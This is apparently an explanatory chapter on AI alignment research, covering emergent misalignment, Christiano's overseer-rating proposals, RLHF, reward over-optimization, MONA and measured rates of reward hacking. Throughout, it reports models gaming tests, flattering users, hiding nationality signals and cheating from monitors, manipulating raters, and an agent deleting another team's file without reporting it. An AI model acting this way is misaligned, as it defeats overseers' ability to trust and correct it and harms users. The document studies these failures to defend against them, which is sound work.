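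Self-fulfilling predictions are a further danger. For example, a trusted oracle's forecast that a bank will fail can cause it to fail. A predictor that took its own influence into account could choose among several self-fulfilling predictions, and the most accurate would be those that made the world easier to predict. Hubinger and colleagues note that dead humans are easier to predict than live ones. People would reject a prediction that looked terrible, so the predictor would favour predictable futures that only look good. Training on old text neither rewards nor discourages taking this influence into account.

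### How narrow training can change a whole character

Developers train models to predict an AI character, the assistant, although Hubinger and colleagues would have preferred to predict only humans. The assistant's safety therefore depends on what kind of character the model has learned. A small amount of bad training data can change that character far more broadly than intended, an effect called emergent misalignment.

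Betley and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that training a model on a narrow task can make it misaligned in unrelated areas. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. When they then asked it selected open-ended questions unrelated to code, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. For instance, it said that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

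In a second version, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant wrote the same kind of code, but the broader misalignment didn't appear. Flawed code is therefore not enough to cause the effect, which also depends on what the code suggests about whoever wrote it.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why such a narrow lesson might spread. Suppose a model initially assigns a 1 in 1,000 probability to the assistant being malicious. A malicious assistant would secretly insert a flaw 90% of the time, and an ordinary one would leave one in by mistake 5% of the time. Each flawed example multiplies the odds of malice by 18. If the examples count as independent evidence, three of them raise the probability to about 85%, and a malicious assistant would behave badly on other subjects too. When a teacher asks for the flaw, both kinds of assistant would provide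 it, so the example gives almost no evidence about which kind the assistant is.

This fits the view of Marks and colleagues that an assistant is a character the model has learned to predict. A real model might not do this calculation, and training might change broad habits directly. But any explanation has to account for the security class result, which is difficult if the model simply learned to write bad code.

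The effect also occurs with training data other than code and in models not made by OpenAI. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2. The model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

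The researchers then pushed the damaged model's internal activity in a direction they had linked to honesty in the original model. Two versions of this method raised the honesty score to 79.4% and 74.6%, both higher than before the bad training, but reduced the rate of misaligned answers only to 24.2% and 20.8%. The model had evidently kept its internal representation of honesty, but restoring its honest behaviour didn't fully correct its other behaviour. Someone with only black-box access couldn't make this repair.

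The damage can also vary a lot from question to question, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, so an overseer who asks only a few questions may miss it. From the model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training, they could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards, which suggests that the damage depends partly on what the model had already learned. None of the other training schedules they tried taught the narrow task as well while leaving the model clearly better aligned.

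Builders should therefore check what the training examples imply about the assistant, as well as whether each answer is acceptable. Broad effects can also be useful. Anthropic found that training Claude on conversations full of thoughtful advice made it less likely to resort to blackmail. But a character that changes this easily is a weak safeguard on its own, especially since later training can also cause misalignment by rewarding shortcuts.

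### Can a copy learn as a person does?

A safe imitator may still be unable to do a human's job over a long period. Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that imitation can capture what a person knows but not how the person learns over weeks or years. A language model might copy "Joe today" well, and also Joe after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics. But it couldn't copy how Joe learned during that month well enough to go on and learn a field that nobody has written about.

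Byrnes's main example is a program that learns the video game Breakout from scratch over a million rounds, changing its own parameters as it goes. Suppose a predictor similar to a language model watches the whole process and learns to predict the next move. Its builders then freeze its parameters, as they usually do after training. To keep improving as the original program would, the predictor would have to reproduce the effects of millions of parameter changes without changing its own parameters. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could do this, but he considers it impossible for a real one.

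Byrnes suggests training a language model only on text from before anybody had invented linear algebra, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicts that it wouldn't understand them well enough to extend the subject, because each idea depends on several others that are also new to it. One commenter replied that the model could write itself explanations and build on them step by step. Byrnes answered that these notes would amount to another textbook, which the model would have to understand afresh each time it produced a token because, unlike a person who learns while taking notes, the model itself would not have changed.

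Nobody has run the experiment, and the commenter's reply is stronger than Byrnes allows. A good explanation can make the next step easier even for a reader whose abilities are fixed, and reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that suit the model itself. Byrnes published his argument in March 2026, eight months before Alpöge released the AI-written, computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That proof shows AI can go well beyond what people have worked out, but it doesn't refute Byrnes, because the models behind today's assistants are not pure imitators.

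His objection also affects the case for safety. A conference assistant that can't learn from its first year may need a person to retrain it before the second. If its builders instead let it keep learning from results, its behaviour will depend on which results they reward, and Cohen and Hutter's argument will no longer apply.

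## How could a reward maximizer be made to serve its user?

A reward maximizer can keep learning from results, but somebody has to decide which results to reward. Christiano studied this problem in its simplest setting, episodic reinforcement learning, where the learner gets a reward after each episode, such as answering one email. The basic contract requires the learner's regret, its shortfall in reward compared with acting as a human would, to stay small. Arbital adds a stronger contract, under which the learner must also do nearly as well as it would have after any simple change to its behaviour that a person could describe, such as "do the same, but check the calendar before promising a room". The contract allows more regret for more complex changes.

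Christiano called this ability "almost a non-assumption". Any algorithm that does well across many real situations could also do well in episodes like these, so anyone who builds a powerful AI will probably have a reward maximizer too. A way to steer it would therefore be useful to almost all of them.

### An overseer's rating as the reward

Christiano's basic reduction, in Arbital's *Steps towards safe AI from online learning*, makes the reward a careful human rating. Hugh, the imaginary human from the steering problem, now acts as the overseer:

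1. The program asks the learner what to do and gets a proposed action.
2. Usually it takes the action at once. On a random fraction of occasions, it first sends the proposal to Hugh.
3. Hugh asks the learner any questions that would help him judge the proposal, then scores it from −1 to 1.
4. The program picks one of Hugh's questions at random, and he scores the learner's answer to it in the same way.

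Each level of questions gets help only from the level below, and at the lowest level Hugh judges alone. The learner commits to its answer before the program decides whether to involve Hugh, so any answer might be scored. As in the coin-flip scheme for predictors, these checks are rare, so Hugh can spend hours on each one.

Hugh can reward anything he can score. If the learner designs a building, he can wait to see whether it stands up. If it proposes a plan, he can have another AI look for flaws in the argument for it. He can also score how the learner reached an answer. For example, Christiano imagines a machine that has to convince a society of blind people that a picture shows a horse. They can't see the picture, but they can check that the machine learned from correctly labelled pictures and that the new one resembles those.

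Scoring a plan by its results gives the learner time to influence the score, perhaps by replacing Hugh with a more agreeable rater. Christiano suggests giving honest work almost the highest possible score and any detected manipulation a very low one. Suppose an honest plan scores 0.9, successful manipulation 1 and failed manipulation −1. Manipulation then has a higher expected score than honest work only if its chance of success is above 95%.

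To keep honest scores that high, Hugh can ask the learner for a better alternative and give the original nearly full marks if the alternative is not much better. This also means he doesn't have to decide what a score of 0.7 means.

### Answers built to score well

The learner looks for the answer that Hugh will score highest, which may not be the best one. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is bad but so persuasive that Hugh gives it a perfect score. Someone who considers ten random plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding such a plan. A maximizer that in effect searches 100,000 plans will almost certainly find one, and will choose it because of its score. A more powerful search is therefore more likely to select a plan that Hugh has scored wrongly, even if he rarely makes mistakes.

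Arbital's *Challenges for safe AI from RL* lists this as the first of four problems with the proposal. An answer might exploit Hugh's biases, threaten him with retaliation for a low rating, or use a security flaw to take over the system that records the score.

Christiano's main defence is to have other AIs protect Hugh. They can find weaknesses in the rating process beforehand, or check a message for manipulation before he reads it. These AIs could manipulate him too, so he would use weaker ones that have less time to think or can send only short messages. Even weaker AIs would check those, and so on, until the last were simple enough for a person to judge directly.

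This works only if an exploit is easier to point out than to use. That is often the case. For example, a visitor can notice that a door has no lock without being able to plan a burglary. Christiano was optimistic because every error he had encountered was, in at least some sense, easier to point out than to exploit. This is weak evidence, because people are unlikely to encounter errors that nobody can point out. Obfuscated arguments, in which the honest debater can't locate the error, are close to a counterexample.

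His second defence is to give the AI regular chances to cheat harmlessly. Hugh could stage debates in which one side gets more time and information but has to defend an obviously false claim. If that side wins, Hugh has found a flaw in his own judgment. An AI that was waiting for a better opportunity might deliberately lose, but Christiano argued that a good episodic learner wouldn't. Under its contract, no simple change to its behaviour would earn it much more reward, so it can't pass up too many easy rewards.

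That argument is weaker against occasional restraint than frequent restraint. If the contract allows a total regret of 100 over 10,000 episodes, the learner could turn down 50 chances to cheat that would each have raised its score from −1 to 1. So staged chances need to be common, and the learner must not be able to tell them from real ones.

### Uneven abilities

An AI might become very good at gaining influence before it can predict what people would approve of. Christiano was not very worried about this, because developers want AI that understands people and would probably build that ability alongside the others. He also thought a crude understanding might be enough. If an AI knew only roughly what people prefer, and that they can somehow tell whether a claim is true by thinking about it, it would already have a reason to explain its plans honestly.

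Language models, which learn from human writing, have largely confirmed Christiano's first expectation. But an AI may act well without being able to explain why, and Hugh depends on its explanations. Because Hugh asks for them only occasionally, the AI can explain much more slowly than it acts, but it has to be able to explain. Christiano thought only experience could show whether it would be able to.

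### Are human values a handicap?

An AI that serves people might lose out to one that simply gathers money and power, because it has to learn what people value and then do something harder than acquiring resources. Christiano replied that it could follow a simple strategy with very little disadvantage: acquire resources, avoid anything really objectionable, keep the user safe, and ask the user later what to do with the resources. He didn't expect an AI to do exactly this, but he argued that a capable learner should score at least as well as this strategy would, so if Hugh judges well, the results should be at least as good.

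This is a good answer to the worry about cost, but it relies on Hugh's ratings, so it is only as strong as the defences against manipulation. It also doesn't help if the most effective way to gain power is something terrible, such as starting a war. Christiano considered that a problem of coordination between people, which exists with or without AI.

### Plans nobody can understand

The AI may also think in concepts that people don't have. Hugh might then be unable to follow a plan however long the AI spent explaining it. He could still check the process that produced the plan, as the blind society does with the horse. For example, he might confirm that a quantity he doesn't understand has predicted reviewers' behaviour accurately for years. This check fails when the AI's reasoning contains no separate predictions to test, only the conclusion that the plan will work well.

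In the worst case, nobody can understand the best plan or the process that produced it, or tell whether the plan is safe, and no AI that is easier to understand can help. People could then judge the plan's safety only by waiting to see what happened. Training could favour a plan that replaced the raters with a hostile AI that gave high ratings. It wouldn't favour one that simply killed everyone, because nobody would be left to rate it highly.

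Christiano thought this case was unlikely but had no compelling argument against it. He considered none of the four problems fatal, but wouldn't have wanted to rely on the proposal. He wanted an argument that it was secure, instead of a list of problems people had thought of and answered.

### Learning the reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning usually needs far more ratings than people can provide. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed training a separate model to predict people's judgments and using its output as the reward. This separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. They assumed that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it, which would let people train agents to do things people can't do themselves.

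Developers of language models have adopted this approach widely, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic recipe:

1. Train a language model to respond to users' requests.
2. Collect people's preferences between its replies, and train a reward model on them.
3. Have the language model write new replies, score them with the reward model, and train it towards higher scores.

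*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic used people's choices between replies to train an assistant. Paid workers talked to a model, saw two replies at each turn and chose the more helpful one. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of the two. The first round produced about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmfulness comparisons.

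The reward model gives each reply a score r. The difference between two scores determines the probability that a person would prefer reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that a person chooses A over B is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, since only the difference matters. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's choices as well as possible.

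A reward model is most reliable on replies like the ones people compared. The last step therefore includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

total reward = r − λ × D(trained model ‖ starting model),

where D is the KL divergence and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Bai and colleagues set λ to 0.001, and D typically stayed below 100, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1. By the formula above, a reply that scores 0.1 higher than another has only a 52.5% chance of being the preferred one. They thought that such a small penalty might be unnecessary. A larger one would hold the model closer to its starting point, but distance is a poor measure of danger. A harmful email can differ from a harmless one by a single word.

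To find out when training began to exploit the reward model, Bai and colleagues divided their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each. They trained the assistant on one model's scores and used the other to check the assistant's replies. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores. This check needs no new human ratings, but it can't detect mistakes that both reward models share.

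They also collected new comparisons from the latest assistants about once a week, to train the reward model on the kind of replies it was now scoring. Leike and colleagues had recommended such updates because agents learn to exploit a reward model that never changes. But the reward model became less accurate at telling replies apart as they improved. Its accuracy was 74% on replies from the first assistant and 67% on those from the latest.

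In one test, workers preferred the resulting assistant's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. This is some evidence that people can train a model to do better than the humans it might otherwise have copied. But the workers weren't expected to check facts carefully, and they often preferred replies with web addresses that didn't work. They agreed with Anthropic's researchers on only about 63% of a sample of comparisons, where random guessing would give 50%.

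Another weakness is that a single score doesn't show what the model is rewarding. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a reward that people can inspect. They turned Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 criteria, such as whether a reply overstates its certainty, and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scores each reply on every criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum:

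reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈₉s₈₉.

The initial weights came from rankings made by AI models. Gaebler and colleagues examined the weights and found that the reward favoured sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. They changed the reward to penalize sycophancy instead, and the trained models became much less sensitive to users' stated opinions, even on topics that the training had not covered.

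This lets a builder see and correct some of a scorer's mistakes before training. However, the researchers picked the best of a fixed set of replies and trained the model to imitate it, which gives the model much less opportunity to find flaws in the 89 scores than full reinforcement learning would.

### Rewarding results or steps

Builders also have to choose when to give the reward. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, such as whether a program passes its tests. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that outcome rewards are hard to exploit if the checker is trustworthy, but they don't show which steps helped. A process reward scores each step, which gives the learner more information, but the scores usually come from a trained model that the learner may exploit. Process scores also take more work to produce. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) mentions two sets of test problems whose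 solutions average 7.1 and 13.4 steps, so people who judge every step make several times as many judgments as people who judge only the result.

Scoring each step of an AI's work doesn't stop it from planning around the scores. Suppose an AI writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and the overseer checks that each test is correct but not whether the tests cover the whole problem. The AI could then choose easy tests so that its program passes them all.

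| Tests the AI writes | Reward for the tests | Reward for passing them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| The same trivial test ten times | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the total, so it teaches the AI to write trivial tests even though the overseer scores both steps.

### MONA

In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggested training each step only on its own reward. In the example, both kinds of test earn 0.9, so training no longer pushes the AI towards the trivial ones, even if the overseer doesn't notice that they are trivial.

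An AI trained in this way might ignore the future altogether, so the overseer adds an approval score for how useful a step looks for the rest of the task. Ordinary training chooses the action that maximizes

reward now + expected later rewards,

while MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", maximizes

reward now + overseer's approval.

The planning then comes from the overseer's foresight. The idea resembles Christiano's approval-directed action, but uses approval as a training reward. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in three settings, using the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash in the first two.

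| Task | What ordinary training taught | What MONA taught |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then a program that passes them | Repeat one trivial test and write a program that passes it without solving the problem | Write varied tests and programs that did better on hidden tests |
| Summarize a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hide the nationality in the tone of the summary | Decide without using nationality |
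| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Block the camera and push in a second box | Push in one box |

In one case from the first task, the problem was to sort a list. The AI with ordinary training wrote a program that returned its input unchanged and ten identical tests that used an already sorted list.

The researchers designed the loan task so that an applicant's nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA scored about 0.4, and ordinary training scored more. The summaries produced under ordinary training never mentioned nationality, but they described the same finances favourably for a Welsh teacher and unfavourably for an English one.

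This experiment shows that ordinary training can teach an AI to send hidden signals, but not that the monitor caused them. The AI hid the nationality in its tone when training penalized any mention of it, which looks like learning to evade a monitor. But it did the same in one run where the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality.

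*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) re-examined published results from the camera task, in which the AI cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and never after MONA. Farquhar and colleagues also started with an AI that always blocked the camera, and MONA training taught it to stop.

### What MONA costs

An AI trained with MONA almost always earns a lower measured reward, because it doesn't learn strategies whose value its overseer can't foresee. The standard example is AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which baffled top players but later proved brilliant. An AI trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. That would be a pure loss in Go, where the rules define winning exactly, but when the reward is imperfect, a strategy nobody understands may be either brilliant or a way to cheat.

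MONA can still do better than imitating an expert. Suppose the approval score is the reward that an expert would earn after each possible step. The AI then picks the best step on the assumption that the expert takes over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an AI that does this at every step earns at least as much as the expert. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think developers can still detect and correct most cheating, but they want it ready for when developers no longer can.

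MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, the AI could still write a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. It could also mislead the overseer about a single step. Builders therefore need each step to be small enough that the overseer can judge it and that it can't do unacceptable harm. This may be very restrictive for a powerful AI.

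The approval must also not depend on the actual outcome. When the researchers based approval on the loan decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the AI learned to hide nationality in the summaries again. This requirement conflicts with Christiano's suggestion that Hugh wait to see how a plan turns out. Waiting gives him better evidence about honest plans but also rewards plans that corrupt the evidence. For a powerful AI, the second effect seems more dangerous, since Hugh may never learn that the evidence was corrupted.

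Asking a more knowledgeable judge has a similar risk. If the overseer uses a prediction market to estimate how well a loan summary will score, traders may notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the predicted score was high.

Most of these experiments used approval that was perfect or easy to provide. Heath replaced the ideal overseer in the camera task with trained models. His best version never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the ideal overseer. It mostly failed to finish the task. However, he trained it for only 1,536 steps, while the original experiments used about a million, so with more training it might improve, or it might start to cheat.

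### Stronger overseers from weaker agents

If an AI can plan only as far ahead as its overseer can see, builders who want a more capable AI need a more capable overseer. Christiano's ALBA, a proposal from 2016, would build one in stages. The first agent is weak and learns from a person's own ratings. The builders then repeat two steps:

1. Have a team of copies of the current agent work together for a long time, so that the team can judge things no single copy could.
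2. Use the team's ratings to train a new agent that is faster than the team and almost as capable.

Suppose ten copies spend an hour on each rating, and the new agent learns to do comparable work in a minute. One minute of its time then replaces 600 minutes of the old agent's. If nothing were lost in any round, after three rounds one minute of the newest agent's time would replace about 400 years of the first agent's.

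ALBA resembles iterated amplification, but the new agent learns from the team's ratings instead of copying its answers. It can therefore find good actions that the team wouldn't have thought of, but it can also find bad ones that the team overrates. The proposal limits this danger by keeping the team more capable than the agent it rates, which should make such bad actions hard for the agent to find. The team has to stay ahead in every round, and the agent will eventually overtake it if teamwork adds less ability than training does.

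Leike and colleagues proposed a similar scheme, recursive reward modeling, in which the assistants have narrower jobs than the agent they help to judge. To train an AI that writes novels, for example, a person might use one assistant to summarize the plot, another to check the grammar and a third to follow how the characters develop. Each job is easier than writing the novel, and people can train the assistants with ordinary ratings.

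The assistants have to check every aspect that matters, because the new agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody checks. If no assistant looks for plagiarism, the highest-scoring novel may be a copy of a famous one. Leike and colleagues suggest training another agent to look for such omissions. They leave open whether the assistants' small mistakes would grow from one round to the next or the process could correct them.

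## What has reward training done to language models?

Developers have trained language models on learned rewards for years, so researchers can now measure how often a learner finds answers that its judge overrates, which Christiano could only predict. The simplest symptom is over-optimization, in which the measured reward keeps rising past a certain point while the true quality of the answers falls.

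### More optimization, worse answers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* without paying for many human ratings. They replaced human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its "gold" scores as the true quality. This model compared 100,000 pairs of replies, and smaller proxy models learned to predict its choices. The researchers then raised a proxy's score by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling and watched the gold score. In best-of-n sampling, an unchanged assistant writes n replies and the proxy picks one.

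With best-of-n, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the chosen replies and the assistant's usual ones. For n replies, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Replies the proxy chooses from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

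In this example, the reply the proxy scores highest out of 60,000 is worse than the one it scores highest out of ten. Gao and colleagues chose the formula based on results for up to 1,000 replies, and it still fit the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log d in place of the d inside the brackets.

Simple random error in the proxy can't explain why the gold score fell. Suppose the proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves centered on zero with the same spread. A reply that the proxy scores at 4 then has an expected true score of 2, and one it scores at 6 has an expected true score of 3. Searching harder raises the expected true score half as much as the proxy's score, but never lowers it. The proxies must have made a worse kind of error, such as very large errors on unusual replies.

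Bigger proxies and more comparisons helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. A penalty for drifting from the starting model had the same effect as stopping training early, which fits Bai and colleagues' suspicion that their small penalty was unnecessary. A larger assistant didn't over-optimize more than a smaller one. This is mildly reassuring, but the larger one had only 6 billion parameters and could only write replies.

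Some developers skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on people's comparisons of replies, but this doesn't avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. Correcting for the length of replies didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

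How far can a builder safely push with a given number of human comparisons? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable improvement is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that the builder allows. Once K passes log M, further training brings no more improvement and risks over-optimization. They proved this for a simplified model and then tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, where it fitted very well.

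Because of the logarithm, extra ratings add little protection. Ignoring constants, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises the limit by only about 9%. A builder with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion to double the limit. However, the proof assumes that builders choose which replies to compare without knowing anything about their quality, so the limit may not apply to weekly updates like those of Bai and colleagues.

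### Learning to flatter

If people consistently make the same mistake when they compare answers, collecting more comparisons won't correct it, because the reward model will learn the mistake more accurately. The best-known example is flattery, or sycophancy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) cites two studies, by Perez and colleagues and by Sharma and colleagues, in which models trained on human feedback matched their answers to a person's stated views, whether or not those views were true.

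A slight human preference for agreement is enough to cause sycophancy. Suppose a reward model scores a reply that agrees with the user's mistaken opinion 0.5 points above one that corrects it. Under the usual formula for converting scores into preferences, people would choose the agreeable reply about 62% of the time. An assistant trained to get the highest score would give the agreeable reply almost every time.

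Ratings can also reward an AI for appearing to succeed, even when the task doesn't involve anyone's opinions. Ngo and colleagues describe a small version of the vault problem. People trained an AI to grab a ball with a claw, but it learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera so that it seemed to be grasping the ball, and its human supervisors rewarded it.

It is hard to say how common flattery is now. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier labelled 328 of the 3,607 incidents as sycophancy and 217 as reward hacking. Nobody verified these reports, and users who enjoy being flattered are unlikely to complain.

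### Cheating on automatic checks

Automatic checks, such as running a program against tests, remove the incentive to flatter because the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But they give the AI being trained an incentive to fool the check. Anthropic gives an old example of an AI that earned rewards at checkpoints in a boat-racing game. It never finished the race because it could earn more by circling the checkpoints forever.

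Language models find less obvious tricks. Palisade Research told several models to win a chess game against Stockfish, an engine far too strong for them. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board, and never won fairly. The earlier o1-preview tried to hack in 36% of 123 runs. These rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary work, because they had been told to win and could not do so honestly.

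The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers a much wider range of tasks and reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. According to CyberScoop, models searched the internet for solutions, attacked unrelated systems and probed the evaluation software for answers. They often didn't admit it, and when a user challenged them, fewer than half called the behaviour wrong. More capable models didn't cheat more often, and the researchers suspect that training methods are the cause. If so, developers can reduce cheating by changing those methods, but a more capable model can do more damage when it cheats.

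### What happens when reasoning is punished

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so an overseer can check it for signs of cheating. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a monitor that reads this reasoning can detect reward hacking in coding tasks. They also tried lowering the reward whenever the monitor caught something. According to Vaid's (2026) summary of the experiment in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, agents under strong training pressure kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intention.

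A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for passing a test and loses 0.5 if its reasoning mentions cheating. An honest attempt passes 60% of the time, and a cheat always passes.

| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.6 |
| Cheats and says so | 0.5 |
| Cheats without saying so | 1.0 |

With the penalty, open cheating earns less reward than honesty, as the builders intended, but silent cheating still earns the most. Ngo and colleagues had warned that punishing a model whenever it is caught may teach it which misbehaviour goes unnoticed.

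Google ran into the same problem when it mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during a training run, as Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Open mentions of hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

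If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start became 126, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty made the model mention its hacks less often, although Google compared only two runs and the affected one was small.

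Google now cites the episode as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. But avoiding that penalty may not be enough. Vaid mentions work by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues in which models penalized only for their final actions still learned to conceal their cheating, and the concealed cheating carried over to new tasks.

### From cheating to wider misalignment

Learning to cheat on coding tests might also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to hack rewards can lead to wider misalignment. The effect resembles the emergent misalignment that follows training on insecure code, except that nobody has to put bad examples into the training data, because the model produces them itself and the reward reinforces them.

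Inoculation prompting, which tells the model to cheat during training, reduced the problem. In a simple case described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, researchers trained a model on examples of cheating on tests, with prompts that asked for the cheating, and the model did not learn to cheat. As with the insecure code for a computer security class, the likely reason is that cheating on request is weak evidence about an assistant's character.

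This repair is easy and rather elegant, but it leaves the faulty tests in place. The model gets its reward for cheating instead of solving the problem, so it may learn less about how to do the work. Builders also have to suspect that the model might cheat on a task before they can write the instruction.

Training a model on discussions of cheating can also change how much it cheats. In preliminary experiments at Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to hack rewards but didn't demonstrate it (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). Depending on the documents, this increased or decreased the models' reward hacking. A published account of a model's cheating could therefore affect later models trained on it.

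### How much do models cheat now?

The security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated at an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
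|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. The seven models with the lowest rates of cheating all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies use reward training heavily, so it evidently doesn't have to lead to cheating on this scale. But Gray Swan can only count the cheating that its scenarios provoke.

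Vaid's experiments show how much the rate of cheating can depend on an agent's surroundings. Each of the 20,111 agents received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code failed. Only a cheat that the instructions forbade could pass the test. An honest agent could accept the failure or report the test.

When Vaid had agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna work alone, 7% cheated. When Vaid put agents in teams that shared a record of their submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. The cause was one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone got that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents whose instructions left it out.

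When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record (34%) cheated anyway. The record still showed these agents working code that passed the test, and none of the honest solutions passed it.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and nothing was marked as accepted. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

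Honest agents could prevent much of the cheating by warning the others early. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 after one message naming the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after two messages. But once a cheat had been accepted into the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But the ranking of models may not be stable. Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Still, a builder who plans to run forty copies of an assistant shouldn't rely on a cheating rate measured on one copy.

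### Do models seek reward, or repeat what worked?

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by an outside evaluator, concluded that the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July seemed driven mainly to learn how their test was scored, not to steal its answers. Reward shapes behaviour whether or not the learner thinks about reward, so this finding does not establish that training gave the agents a desire for high scores.

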